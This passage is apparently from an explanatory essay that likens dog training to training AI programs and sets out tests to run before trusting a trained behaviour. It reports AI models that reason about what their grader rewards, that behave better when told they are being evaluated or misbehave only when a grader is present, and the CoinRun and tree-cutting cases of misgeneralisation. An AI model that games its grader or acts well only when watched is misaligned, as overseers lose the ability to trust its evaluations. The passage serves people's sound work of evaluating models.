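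The dog may also make the opposite mistake and sit whenever anyone gives any command. To prevent this, trainers use the right cue and a similar wrong one in the same session, and reward the response only when it follows the right one. They have to do this before the habit gets too strong, or the dog will never produce the other response for them to reward.

Extinction is a further problem that the coin-seeking program does not have. A puppy that has learned not to jump up at people may start again if nobody at home enforces the rule. One large reward can also undo training, as when a well-trained dog is left alone with a Thanksgiving turkey. These are a practitioner's observations rather than experiments, but they fit the extinction research in the first section.

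### Tests to run before relying on the result

The easiest test is to change things that shouldn't affect the behaviour. The dog's owner can say "sit" at home, have a friend say it, and say it with no biscuit in sight. The owner should also say a different word in class, because a dog that sits for every word would pass the other tests. For a program, the equivalent changes are new levels, new wording and different graders.

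Separating goals that coincided in training takes more thought. A trainer has to list other rules that would have earned the same rewards, then find a situation in which each rule leads to different behaviour, so the tests can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun program wasn't following the coin, but not whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. Telling those two apart required a wall the program could run through.

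Taking away a dog's food reward shows how long the behaviour lasts without it, and trainers who want the behaviour to last reduce the food gradually. A program whose weights no longer change won't lose a behaviour when the reward stops, but it may still respond to signs that someone is scoring it. Qi and colleagues' model looked fine without a grader but misbehaved with one, so the trainer needs to test both ways, ideally including a grader that rewards the wrong thing.

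A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what their grader will reward. In a small experiment, Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misbehaving model it was being evaluated improved its behaviour more than telling it to act ethically. So a good result on an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

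A trainer also needs to repeat the tests, since the learner or its surroundings may change. Dogs need occasional rewards in ordinary life, and a language model can change whenever its developers train it on something new. The learner can also cause the change. Shah and colleagues describe a program that earned reward for cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It was clumsy at first, so getting better at cutting always increased its reward. Once it could clear nearly the whole forest, its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where a cleared forest never grew back, it could not recover.
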